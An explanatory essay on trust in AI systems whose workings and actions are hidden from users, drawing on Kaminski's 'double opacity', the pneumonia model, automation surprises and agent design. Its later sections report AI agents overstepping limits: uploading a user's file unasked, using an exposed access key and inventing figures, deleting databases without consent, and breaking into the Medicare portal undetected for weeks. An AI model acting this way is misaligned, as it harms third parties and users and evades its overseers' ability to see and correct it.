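# Trust in AI systems whose workings and actions are both hidden from their users

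## Two things a user may be unable to see

A person who relies on an AI system faces double opacity when she can see neither how the system works nor what it did in the case at hand. The philosopher Andreas Kaminski named this situation in *Trust and AI* (2023), a set of lecture slides. It has become common because people now hand whole errands to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment service. Often the person gets back little more than a short message that the errand is done. It is then a philosophical and practical problem what grounds she has for trusting the system or anyone connected with it.

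Suppose a user asks an AI agent to read a year of her bank statements, cancel the subscriptions she no longer uses and claim any refunds she is owed. She gives it access to the statements, her mailbox and a browser. Twenty minutes later, the agent reports in one paragraph that it found eleven subscriptions, cancelled four that she was not using and claimed refunds on two of those, and that the money should arrive within ten working days.

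She cannot tell why the agent picked those four. It runs on a large language model, which is a kind of neural network. In the 2025 *Jahrbuch Technikphilosophie*, the philosopher Boge describes such networks as complex nestings of linear and nonlinear functions with sometimes hundreds of billions of free parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A list of those numbers would not explain to her why the agent counted a gym membership as unused but not a newspaper. This is an example of model opacity, which means that the user cannot know or follow how the system gets from input to output, whether because of trade secrecy, her own lack of training or the system's size.

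The other difficulty, action opacity, has little to do with neural networks. It means that the user cannot tell what the system did in a given case, how it did it, or how well it worked. Kaminski groups these three questions together, and all of them apply here.

- *What is the output?* The user has a paragraph of text, but the results she cares about lie with four other companies, where an account is now closed, or merely paused, or untouched.
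- *How was it generated?* A bank statement records that money went out each month. It holds no record of whether anybody watched the films. The agent must have got its idea of "unused" from somewhere else, perhaps from a search of her mailbox, perhaps from a guess. It may also have won a refund by telling a company that she never authorised the payment, which she would certainly want to know.
- *How well does it work?* If a monthly charge stops, she can find out within weeks. With a subscription that renews once a year she may have to wait eleven months. A fifth unused subscription that the agent overlooked will stay overlooked unless she reads the statements herself, and that was the job she wanted to be rid of.

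The question of how an output came about is separate from model opacity, because different information would resolve each. A complete log of the agent's clicks, searches and messages would let the user reconstruct what happened to her accounts, but the model would remain just as opaque. Even a complete theory of the model, if anybody had one, would not show whether a confirmation page loaded that afternoon. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly argues that traces and explanations make an agent's behaviour easier to follow but give no direct access to the internal state that produced it.

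Since each kind of opacity can occur without the other, there are four combinations.

| | The user can see what the system did | The user cannot see what the system did |
|---|---|---|
| **The user can see how it works** | A mail rule she wrote herself, which moves every message from her landlord into one folder | A garden watering timer, set for six each morning, while she is abroad for a fortnight |
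| **The user cannot see how it works** | Dictation software that turns her speech into text on the screen | The AI agent that cancels her subscriptions and sends back one paragraph |

Model opacity may matter little in daily life. Someone using dictation software knows what she said and can read the output, so she catches most wrong words without knowing why the software produced them. By contrast, the owner of a watering timer completely understands its clock and valve, but she cannot tell from abroad whether the water ran. Even if her tomatoes are alive when she gets home, rain may have watered them.

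The boundaries between the table's cells are gradual. An agent that attached the four companies' confirmation emails to its summary would move only partway to the left, because the emails would not show what it had overlooked.

### Where the pairing comes from

Kaminski, who teaches philosophy of science and technology at the Technical University of Darmstadt, paired model opacity with action opacity in slides dated 4 August 2023, but the slides use several names for the second. It is "action success" in the first agenda, "pragmatic opacity" in the diagram that lists the three questions, and "action" in a later agenda. These names are not quite equivalent, since "action success" covers only the question of how well the system worked, while "action opacity" can cover all three. The Heinz Nixdorf Institute's *HNI Forum on 2nd May 2024* (2024), which announced a talk on the subject, used "pragmatic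 opacity" and credited the term to Kaminski. It distinguished the term from "epistemic opacity", by which the institute meant systems that are opaque even to experts.

The slides' four examples of double opacity are more mixed than that label suggests. The longest is about pneumonia. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues used data on 15,000 patients to compare several models for sorting patients into high and low risk, and a neural network was significantly more accurate than the rest. But a colleague who had built a rule-based model, in which anyone can read the rules, noticed a strange rule that classed patients with a history of asthma as low-risk and recommended treating them as outpatients. Medical experts explained that asthma patients in the data had died less often because hospitals watched them so closely. Caruana did not want doctors to use the neural network, because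 he reasoned that it must contain the same rule where nobody could easily find it, and perhaps other equally dangerous rules that the simpler model had never learned.

That example mainly concerns hidden workings. Another of Kaminski's examples, a 2009 test of an anti-collision system called PRORETA, is more about hidden actions. The experimenters did not tell the drivers that the car could brake and steer by itself. They made obstacles appear suddenly, measured how the driver and the system reacted, and interviewed the drivers afterwards. After missing an obstacle, a driver in such a car has to work out whether she or the car avoided it, and knowledge of control engineering is not enough to determine which.

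The remaining two examples are a query to ChatGPT about slowness in Wittgenstein's thinking and a search engine that learns its user's preferences. With the search engine, according to the slides, the material searched, the learned model, and the user's own preferences and search habits all change at once. If she gets different results this week, she can hardly tell which of the three has changed. None of the four examples is an AI agent that carries out tasks on other people's websites, so applying the pairing to agents extends it. The three questions about action are, if anything, more applicable to agents than to these examples.

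Double opacity is still one philosopher's distinction and not yet an established term. Even Kaminski's own chapter on trust in AI, in Bücker, Düwell and colleagues' *Trust, Responsibility, and Digital Governance* (2026), refers to the opacity of models but builds its argument on other concepts. Other writers have begun to name similar gaps. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposal for documenting the security risks of AI agents, uses "capability opacity" for the lack of a structured account of what an agent can access, remember, change, delegate and afterwards prove. This only partly overlaps with action opacity, because it is mostly about what an agent can do. The user in the example could have a complete list of the agent's permissions and still not know which of them it used.

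### Trust and reliance

People depend on many things they cannot check, not only AI. In *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies*, the sociologist Georg Simmel (1906) observed that modern life rests on countless presuppositions that the individual can never trace to their origins and verify. His examples were an economy that runs more and more on credit, and science, where most investigators have to use results they cannot directly check. (Kaminski quotes the passage from Simmel's German book of 1908.) Simmel places confidence in another person between knowing and not knowing, since someone who knows everything has no need to trust and someone who knows nothing has no basis for it. Double opacity brings a user closer to knowing nothing, but she is seldom completely ignorant, because she still knows which company sold her the agent, and perhaps that it served a friend well.

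Kaminski reduces trust to three elements. The person who trusts depends on others in a way that can lead to harm, accepts this dependence without trying to avoid or reduce it, and can have reasons for accepting it, though not always good ones. In the subscription case, the user depends on an agent that can lose her money, close an account she needs or put false claims in her name. She accepts this dependence when she reads the summary instead of going through the statements herself, but her reasons for accepting it are harder to identify.

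Much of the present vocabulary of trust comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, who complained in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that moral philosophy had kept a "strange silence" on the subject. She defined trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She added that reasonable trust needs good grounds for such confidence, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. She also described trust as a three-place relation: A trusts B with some valued thing C. A hands over part of the care of C and normally leaves B some discretion about how to look after it. In her later Tanner Lectures, *Trust*, Baier counts belief in B's competence and goodwill among the grounds for A's willingness to give B that discretion.

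This analysis is hard to apply to errands that nobody watches, because the trusted party has discretion. One can betray a trust by doing too much, as Baier shows with a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. Even if he means well, he has gone beyond what the parents left in his care. The parents will see the paint when they come home. An agent asked to cancel unused subscriptions would overstep in the same way if it also moved its user to a cheaper phone contract, but if the summary omitted the change, she might not notice until she next travelled and found that her calls no longer worked.

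Trust requires more than reliance. Someone who relies on a thing acts on the expectation that it will work, but has no moral claim on it. Trust involves accepting dependence on another who could do harm, on good or bad grounds, and philosophers disagree about what else it requires.

For Baier, trust differs from mere reliance in that it depends on the other's good will. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. By that standard, it is doubtful whether anyone can trust software rather than just rely on it. Kaminski and others dispute the point. But a provider, the company that offers the system, can betray the user in the full sense of the word.

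### Hidden from whom

*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so a system can be opaque to one person and not to another. It uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases where a system is opaque only to its users. In those cases, somebody with power over the system has decided to keep it that way and could find a justification for the output if they wanted to. The agent's actions may well be opaque in this way to the user with the subscriptions. If the provider has logged every page the agent opened and every message it sent, the log is on the provider's server, and the provider could choose to show it to her.

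The Heinz Nixdorf Institute likewise begins by asking for whom a system is opaque and why. It distinguishes between business secrecy, users' lack of the knowledge or skill to assess a system, and opacity that even experts cannot overcome. Disclosure addresses secrecy and education addresses lack of skill, but neither helps much when experts cannot understand the system either.

Experts are often unable to see the workings of large language models too. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classes these models as opaque both in practice and in principle, and Bücker and colleagues note that developers and computer scientists often cannot account for every aspect of a system's behaviour. Model opacity therefore usually affects even the people who built the system to some degree, whereas the provider can often see an agent's actions if somebody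 kept a record. Even then, the record covers only the agent's side, so the provider may not know whether the gym really closed the account.

Technical skill and access to logs help, but less than one might hope. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners about the AI agents they work with, and found that 73.9% review an agent's changes by hand, 67.0% check its reasoning trace or logs, and 39.1% use another tool or agent to check the work. Yet 62.6% expressed doubt about actions that agents claimed to be taking. This figure measures doubt, not error, and people who check a lot may have learned to be wary. Still, these practitioners can read code and often have the logs, whereas the user with the bank statements has neither the training nor the log.

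Some users could see more of what their AI does but choose not to. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions that act on their own initiative, lists operations that users may never see, among them a "forgetting" that archives records about the user instead of erasing them. But several participants chose to limit what they saw, out of respect for the companion's privacy. One set up an email channel partly so that she would not have to read the agent's letters. A user who makes such a choice can reverse it. Another participant, who rarely interfered with her agent's diaries, stepped in as soon as it disclosed her occupation on a public forum. She could do so because the disclosure was visible to her. By contrast, when an agent sends a company's complaints desk a refund request containing a false claim, the user it acts for may never hear of it.

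## Hidden workings

The user with the bank statements cannot tell why the agent counted her gym membership as unused. The standard definition of this condition comes from the philosophy of computer simulation, which examines scientists' reliance on programs that run far more steps than anyone could check by hand. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of them.

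Ordinary opacity can therefore end through study. A program may become transparent to an engineer who spends a week reading its code, yet remain opaque to her colleague. Essential opacity is permanent because no human has the time or memory to go through every step. The definition is strict, since one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. It is also broad, because "process" could cover an agent's clicks and emails as well as the model's internal calculations, so the definition alone does not separate model opacity from action opacity.

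### Opaque to whom, and how far

Humphreys ties essential opacity to the nature of a particular X, which leaves open whether a cleverer X would do better. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, take up that question with the help of an imaginary being from the mathematician Laplace, an intelligence vast enough to calculate the whole future from the present. They call opacity contingent if it depends on the limits of whoever is looking, and fundamental if it would defeat any agent whatsoever. Leaving out a clause about the agent's nature, their definition of fundamental opacity is

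$$O_f(p) \leftrightarrow \forall X\,\forall t\,\exists i\,\big(\neg K(X,i,t)\wedge R(i,X,t)\big)$$

The formula means that for every agent X and every time t, there is some piece of information i about the process p that is relevant to X and that X does not know at t. Without "for every agent X", it describes essential opacity to a particular X. Both versions replace "cannot know" with "never knows", which avoids strong claims about what is possible. The drawback is that a fact nobody ever looks up would count as hidden in the same way as one that nobody could find.

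By this standard, neural networks are only contingently opaque. Their training follows a written algorithm, and a demon who knew the data and the starting values could recompute every step. Boge and Grünke's candidate for fundamental opacity is the exact velocity of a particle in Bohmian versions of quantum theory, which no conceivable experiment can reveal. The subscription user cannot do what the demon can, so the distinction does not help her today, but it implies that better tools could in principle make networks less opaque. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulation and machine learning neither arises from a person's limits nor responds to changes in them.

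A different objection concerns the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that a computation can be divided into steps in many ways. If the steps are large, such as "solve the equations for the year 2050", each is clearly relevant, but there are few of them and a scientist can know their results. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Either way, it is hard to conclude that simulations are opaque. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that it is "difficult for humans to know and to understand why its outcomes arise", which allows comparisons between methods. This definition also fits the user's complaint better, because she wants to know why the gym and not the newspaper, and a list of every multiplication would not tell her.

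Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, asks whether "opacity" names a single problem. He treats researchers' complaints, such as difficulty predicting a model's outputs, as symptoms, and Humphreys's definition of opacity as a possible diagnosis. He concludes that the diagnosis fits some forms of machine learning but explains only part of the difficulty. Another partial cause is that researchers lack informative descriptions of models at a higher level than the individual calculations. One can use "opacity" for all these difficulties or only for one central cause. The broader use seems safer when the question is trust, provided one keeps the causes distinct, since a remedy for one may not address another.

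### Why a neural network is hard to read

A tiny network shows where the difficulty starts. Boge and Grünke use the example of "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. One set of parameters that works is

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2$$

With one input on, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1. With both on, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 0. The "max" makes the network nonlinear because it holds h₂ at zero until both inputs are on. The −2 in the last formula therefore matters in only one of the four possible cases, when both inputs are on and it lowers the output from 2 to 0. The individual numbers also have no fixed meaning, since doubling the weights in the formula for h₁ and halving the weight of h₁ in the output would leave the network's outputs unchanged.

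A patient reader can still work all this out for a network with two hidden units. Boge and Grünke also discuss a network for particle physics that has five hidden layers of 300 units each. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, there are 360,000 weights between the hidden layers, but more than two trillion paths through them. Language models have far more parameters.

A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the network's parameters. It compares the network's output with the desired one, calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and moves all of them a small step in the direction that reduces the error. It may repeat this over tens of thousands of passes. The finished network contains no record of those steps, so a programmer cannot explain why a parameter has a particular value, as they could explain a line of ordinary code.

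The form in which networks hold information also makes their workings hard to understand. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, call this "foreign representation". A network may have learned something close to the human concept of a tree but spread it over many units, in which case a specialist can try to map the pattern back to the concept. Or it may respond to subtle patterns that mean nothing to people and for which no word exists.

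### The pneumonia case

Kaminski's example of a pneumonia study shows what can be hidden in such a network. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the study more fully than his slides do. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana and colleagues reanalysed data on 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. The data include 46 features for each patient, such as age, heart rate and history of asthma.

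The neural networks' lead over the simpler models varied by dataset. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset, the network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature one weight, scored 0.77. On the dataset with 14,199 patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

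The rule-based system's asthma rule reflected a true pattern, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care. But a hospital that sent them home because of their low risk would have removed the care that made their risk low. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the mistake, since those with asthma had also received intensive care.

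The researchers could have corrected the network's mistake about asthma, for example by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they could not have corrected mistakes they did not know about. For example, the network might also have learned that pregnancy lowers risk if pregnant women had received aggressive treatment too. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers could find the responsible weight and change it.

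Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model that people can still read. It adds up separate contributions to the risk score:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Each f_j is a curve for one feature, each f_ij is a heat map for a pair of features, and g converts the expected outcome into a score. The model has 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairwise terms, and a doctor can inspect all of them. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It contained the asthma pattern again, and it also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, probably for similar reasons. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, suggests that the 1990s network had also learned such patterns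 for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed them, because the rule-based system had not learned those rules.

This is good evidence that an accurate network can contain dangerous errors that its users have no way to suspect, but weaker evidence that readable models can replace opaque ones. The new model did well on a table with 46 columns, but a model made of 56 graphs could not handle a task like reading a mailbox and writing to a gym.

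### Other causes and other remedies

A model may be opaque to a user for reasons that have little to do with the network itself. When a company conceals how its system works, outsiders can sometimes reverse-engineer it. Mann and colleagues mention attempts to do this with the German credit score SCHUFA and with COMPAS, an American system that scores the risk of reoffending. Open-source alternatives and laws that force disclosure are other options. None of these would make a large network intelligible to someone without training, who would still need education, an explanation written for them, or an expert to defer to. That expert may in turn depend on colleagues whose work they cannot assess.

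Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls opacity shallow when it affects only users, and standard or "black box" when it affects experts as well, even after research. He reserves "deep opacity" for not knowing what a body of data might reveal. Suppose the provider promises to keep only anonymised copies of the user's bank statements. An expert can say what today's methods would extract from them, but not what a future method would find or what combining them with another dataset would reveal. Even someone who fully understood the agent's model would not know this. One remedy is to add calibrated noise to the data or to the answers a database gives, which limits what anyone can learn about an individual.

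### When the model changes

Providers update their models, partly because performance can decline when the world no longer resembles the training data. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from a previous version for the same input. If the agent kept the user's newspaper subscription in spring but would cancel it in autumn on the same evidence, a notice that the provider has installed a new version would not explain why the decision changed or whether the new one is better. She may not even be able to tell whether the update caused the difference, since language models commonly choose their words partly at random.

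Hatherley is concerned about people who have learned when to rely on a system. He cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which updates made that knowledge out of date, and the joint performance of people and system dropped sharply until the users adjusted. Even a more accurate model can have this effect. Suppose the old version is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the new one in 90, but the new one is wrong in 8 of the 80 that the old one got right. Bansal's compatibility score, the share of previously correct cases that stay correct, is then 72/80, or 0.9. Those 8 new errors are especially risky because they occur in cases that users had good reason to stop checking.

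Developers can aim for a high compatibility score or publish an "update card" with each new version. Hatherley doubts that such cards would help much, because they describe a model's general characteristics rather than how its reasoning has changed, and nobody could keep up with them if updates came every other day. Ordinary explanation tools describe only the current version. He would like tools that explain why two versions differ, though they too might produce plausible stories instead of the real cause.

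More information is not always better. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) notes that the relevant facts may not exist in usable form, may be inaccessible to the user, or may reach her in a form she cannot use, such as technical documentation during acute care. The paper proposes that providers report only changes large enough to matter for a given user's reliance on the system. This works only if someone chooses the threshold well, and the user would have to trust that choice.

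### What specialists can see

Interpretability research tries to find out what the numbers inside a network do. Boge and Grünke describe an early approach in which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked how much information each layer carried about the input and the desired output during training. The networks had at most seven hidden layers of 2 to 12 units, which is tiny compared with a language model.

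In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced parts of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They used a substitute network that they had trained to imitate the model's internal calculations in units that are easier to interpret. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found activity corresponding to "Texas" before it produced "Austin". When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the "Texas" pattern helped to cause the original answer.

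The researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the method captured only a fraction of what the model did. According to Anthropic, understanding the results took a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words. A year of bank statements and a mailbox are far longer, and newer models have replaced the one in the study. Such successes are compatible with Beisbart's 2026 complaint about missing higher-level descriptions, because specialists can explain some individual answers without having a general account of how the model decides.

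Little of this work reaches users. It requires access to a model's internal activity, which providers of closed models do not normally give to customers, and most customers would learn little from a diagram of interacting features anyway. Mann and colleagues observed in 2023 that most explanation methods served computer scientists and neglected the laypeople who use AI systems or are affected by their decisions. Simplifying the findings also risks giving false reassurance. Hatherley cites research in which explanation tools produced reassuring pictures even for untrained networks. Users usually see more text from the model instead, sometimes including a summary of its chain of thought, the working it writes before an answer. This text is itself an output of the process they want to understand.

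## Hidden actions

A system's actions can be hidden in three ways, which correspond to Kaminski's questions about what the output is, how it came about and how well it works. The act is hidden when the user cannot tell which of several things the system did. The means are hidden when she knows what it did but not which steps, sources or statements it used. The success is hidden when she cannot tell whether the result serves her purpose. Kaminski's word "output" suits a program that returns a label or a text, but "act" is a better word for what an agent does, since it also changes things on other people's computers.

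The refunds in the subscription errand show that a user can know what an agent did without knowing how it did it or how successful it was. Suppose a company emails the user to confirm that it has refunded £40. She now knows that the agent obtained a refund, but not how, because it may have pointed to a clause in the contract or invented a stay in hospital. She also does not know how successful it was, since the company's terms may have entitled her to £90. The evidence for the act, the means and the success is in three different places.

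| What is hidden | In the subscription errand | What would reveal it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Whether the company paid a refund | The company's record of the payment | The company and, after some days, the user's bank |
| The means | What the agent wrote to get the refund | The message itself | The company, the provider if it keeps logs, and the user if the agent wrote from her mailbox |
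| The success | Whether £40 was all she could claim | The company's terms and her past payments, read together | Anyone with the documents, some time and a little knowledge of consumer law |

If the user cannot tell whether the agent contacted a company, she cannot judge what it wrote. She can also infer little from a visible success about what the agent did. If a monthly charge disappears from her bank statement, the agent may have cancelled the subscription, or her card may have expired.

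### Drivers and pilots

The drivers in the PRORETA test could see that the car had missed an obstacle without knowing how far this was their own doing or the system's. Rolf Isermann and colleagues, whose 2009 account Kaminski cites, kept the drivers occupied by having them follow a navigation system. The experimenters could work out from their measurements how much the driver and the car had each contributed, whereas the driver had only what she had seen and felt. Comparing her interview with the measurements would reveal any mistake about her own contribution.

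The driver might credit herself with a quick reaction that was the car's, and afterwards drive as if she had reflexes she lacks. Or she might blame the car for a swerve she made herself. In both cases, her experience would give her a false idea of what the car can do.

People may also resist an action that they do not recognise. *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention* (Fricke, Schieben and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulator study in which forty people faced an inevitable collision and the car steered automatically. On the first drive, when the participants knew nothing about the system, most of them gripped the wheel hard or steered against the intervention, so some were working against a manoeuvre meant to protect them. A strong grip is an understandable response to a wheel that turns by itself, but the proportion who react this way may differ on a road, because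 a simulator cannot reproduce the fear or the forces of a real emergency.

Carmakers can decide how much of the car's automatic steering the driver feels. The car could turn its front wheels without moving the steering wheel, so the driver would have no movement to resist. But according to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, the steering wheel would then no longer match the position of the road wheels, and it is not obvious how the driver would take back control.

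Automation surprises even pilots, who have far more training than drivers and a panel of instruments. When automated flight control first came into airliners, the researcher Earl Wiener observed that pilots wanted to know what the system was doing, why it was doing it and what it would do next. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) describes situations in which the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. This often happens without any fault in the equipment. A pilot selects the wrong mode, or enters a value that has a different meaning in the current mode, and the system carries out the instruction. On early Airbus A320s, for example, "33" on one dial could mean a descent angle of 3.3 degrees or a much steeper descent of 3,300 feet per minute, depending on the mode. The gap between what the crew believe the aircraft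 is doing and what it is actually doing can then widen until it moves in a way they cannot explain.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, combined pilots' accounts of flying with the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its planned route, with an experiment on how well pilots understood and kept track of it. The cockpit usually displays the current mode, but pilots may not look at it or may not grasp what follows from it.

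The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing had left it out of the manual, so pilots could not have looked it up. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor in use gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times while the crew tried to bring it back up. All 189 people on board died. Another 157 died in March 2019, when MCAS again responded to a faulty reading on an Ethiopian Airlines flight.

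MCAS followed a rule that its engineers could state, unlike a neural network. The first crew's difficulty was almost entirely action opacity, since they could feel the nose drop but did not know what was moving it. The second accident is a less clear example because Boeing had by then told airlines about MCAS, which gave the crew a better chance of identifying the cause. They still had only minutes to do so, with several warnings going off at once.

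### Answers that are hard to judge

In other cases, the user can see everything the system delivers and still cannot judge it. When Kaminski asked ChatGPT about slowness in Wittgenstein's thinking, he could see the whole answer, but judging it required comparing it with Wittgenstein's writings. For comparison, Kaminski cites volume 8 of the German edition, which includes a remark that the winner of a race in philosophy is the one who can run most slowly. A reader with the book could check within minutes whether an answer quoted the remark correctly.

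It would take her much longer to find out whether slowness was important to Wittgenstein or whether the answer had left out passages that suggest otherwise. She would need to know his work well, and people who do have less reason to ask. Many chatbots now link to sources, which helps with the first check but does little for the second.

Finished work can be equally hard to assess when an agent produces it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These are the company's own estimates, but they are not flattering, since they imply that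 its agents still failed at more than half of such tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. OpenAI's researchers have the expertise to find these mistakes, but a shop owner who orders a market analysis because she cannot do one herself sees a tidy document whether or not it contains them.

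Expertise is less help with Kaminski's search engine, which learns its user's preferences. One can write the results that she gets in week t as

$$r_t = S(D_t,\; M_t,\; q_t)$$

where D is the material searched, M is what the engine has learned, and q is what the user brings to the search, such as her choice of words. All three change over time, but she can separate their effects to some extent. If she types the same query on the same day on a friend's computer, D and q stay roughly the same, and any difference probably comes from M.

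She cannot learn from any such test whether the engine serves her better than it did a year ago. The engine learns from what she clicks, she can click only on what it shows her, and her tastes may change with what she reads. If she is now content with her results, the engine may have learned what she likes, or she may have come to like what it offers, in which case the standard by which she judges the engine has changed too. Kaminski calls the user's preferences "learned" too.

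### What agents show their users

In 1995, a writer named Lanir defined an agent as a program with an interface so obscure that its user has to think of it as a quirky but powerful person. Today's agents do much of their work out of sight, so what users know about it depends heavily on what the designers chose to display. *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, by the user-experience researcher Victor Yocco, describes two extremes. A "black box" shows nothing until the result is ready, while a "data dump" streams every log line to users, who soon ignore it and lack the context to fix the problem when something breaks.

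Yocco gives the example of an insurance company that he calls Meridian. Its AI agent examines photographs of a damaged car and a police report, and proposes a payout range. At first the screen displayed only "Calculating Claim Status", and customers doubted whether the agent had looked at the police report, which described mitigating circumstances. The designers replaced this message with three, about assessing the photographs, reviewing the report and verifying the policy. The agent took as long as before, but according to Yocco the customers regained their confidence.

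This example is better evidence of how customers felt than of what they knew. Yocco reports no test of whether they caught more mistakes, and the message "Reviewing Police Report" would look the same if the agent had misread the report. He also recommends testing different messages on people and asking which version of the AI feels safer. This is a sensible way to find confusing wording, but a company that chose its messages by this method alone could make an unreliable agent seem safe. Yocco also often finds that the software returns only a general "working" status, so designers have nothing more specific to display until engineers change the software.

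Designers must also decide which events to hide from users. Meridian's system recorded more than 50 events per claim. Its designers hid a routine server check because they considered it technical and unimportant, but showed the comparison of the repair estimate with the car's market value because it affected the payout. This sorting works as long as the designers can foresee which events will matter to the user.

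Users may not foresee how a model will complete a task. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes a case that OpenAI discovered in May 2026, in which someone asked an unreleased model for the names and identifiers of all lakes larger than five million square metres. The model found the correct answer with Python, but it needed a web page to cite beside the answer, so it uploaded a file to the internet without the user's knowledge. A list of lakes is harmless, but uploading a year of bank statements in the same way would be a serious breach of privacy. On a screen designed like Meridian's, the upload might easily have counted as a technical detail.

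The correct answer gave the user no reason to look further. In another case from the same set of disclosures, a model was answering a routine question about earnings in a California county when it used, without authorisation, an access key that someone had left exposed. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up. A user who caught the invented figures would still not know that the model had used somebody else's key.

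Some hidden acts come to light because they harm the user. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. One partly AI-generated entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), records reports from July 2026 that the model GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files and entire operational databases without consent. A business soon notices that its own database is gone, but it is much less likely to notice that its AI system has broken into somebody else's.

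### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the company did not find out until August. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test of its capabilities. The agent was not a commercial product and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

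Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, personal information or credentials.

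The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. A figure for medical spending looks the same whether it comes from a published table or a hacked file, so someone who read only the agent's findings would probably have had no reason to suspect an intrusion. The staff of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, could in principle have noticed it, but they did not. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

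OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, in a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. Routine monitoring had apparently missed it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review followed revelations that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54 days. After learning of it, the company waited another 30 days before emailing an address at Services Australia that takes security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, admitted fault for the late disclosure. He told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned that it was better "to inform, even with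 partial information".

Because the agent was tested without the usual safeguards, the test is poor evidence of how often commercial agents do such things, but better evidence of how long an action can stay hidden. OpenAI had built the agent, given it the task and kept the records, so it was far better placed than any ordinary user to discover the action, and it still took nearly eight weeks to do so.

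### Would a log be enough?

OpenAI could eventually discover the break-in because it had records of what the agent had done. A provider could also help the user by keeping a complete log and showing it to her, since without one she may never be able to settle a dispute about what happened. The log would not necessarily end action opacity, because how much she can learn from it depends on her skill, when she reads it and how long it is.

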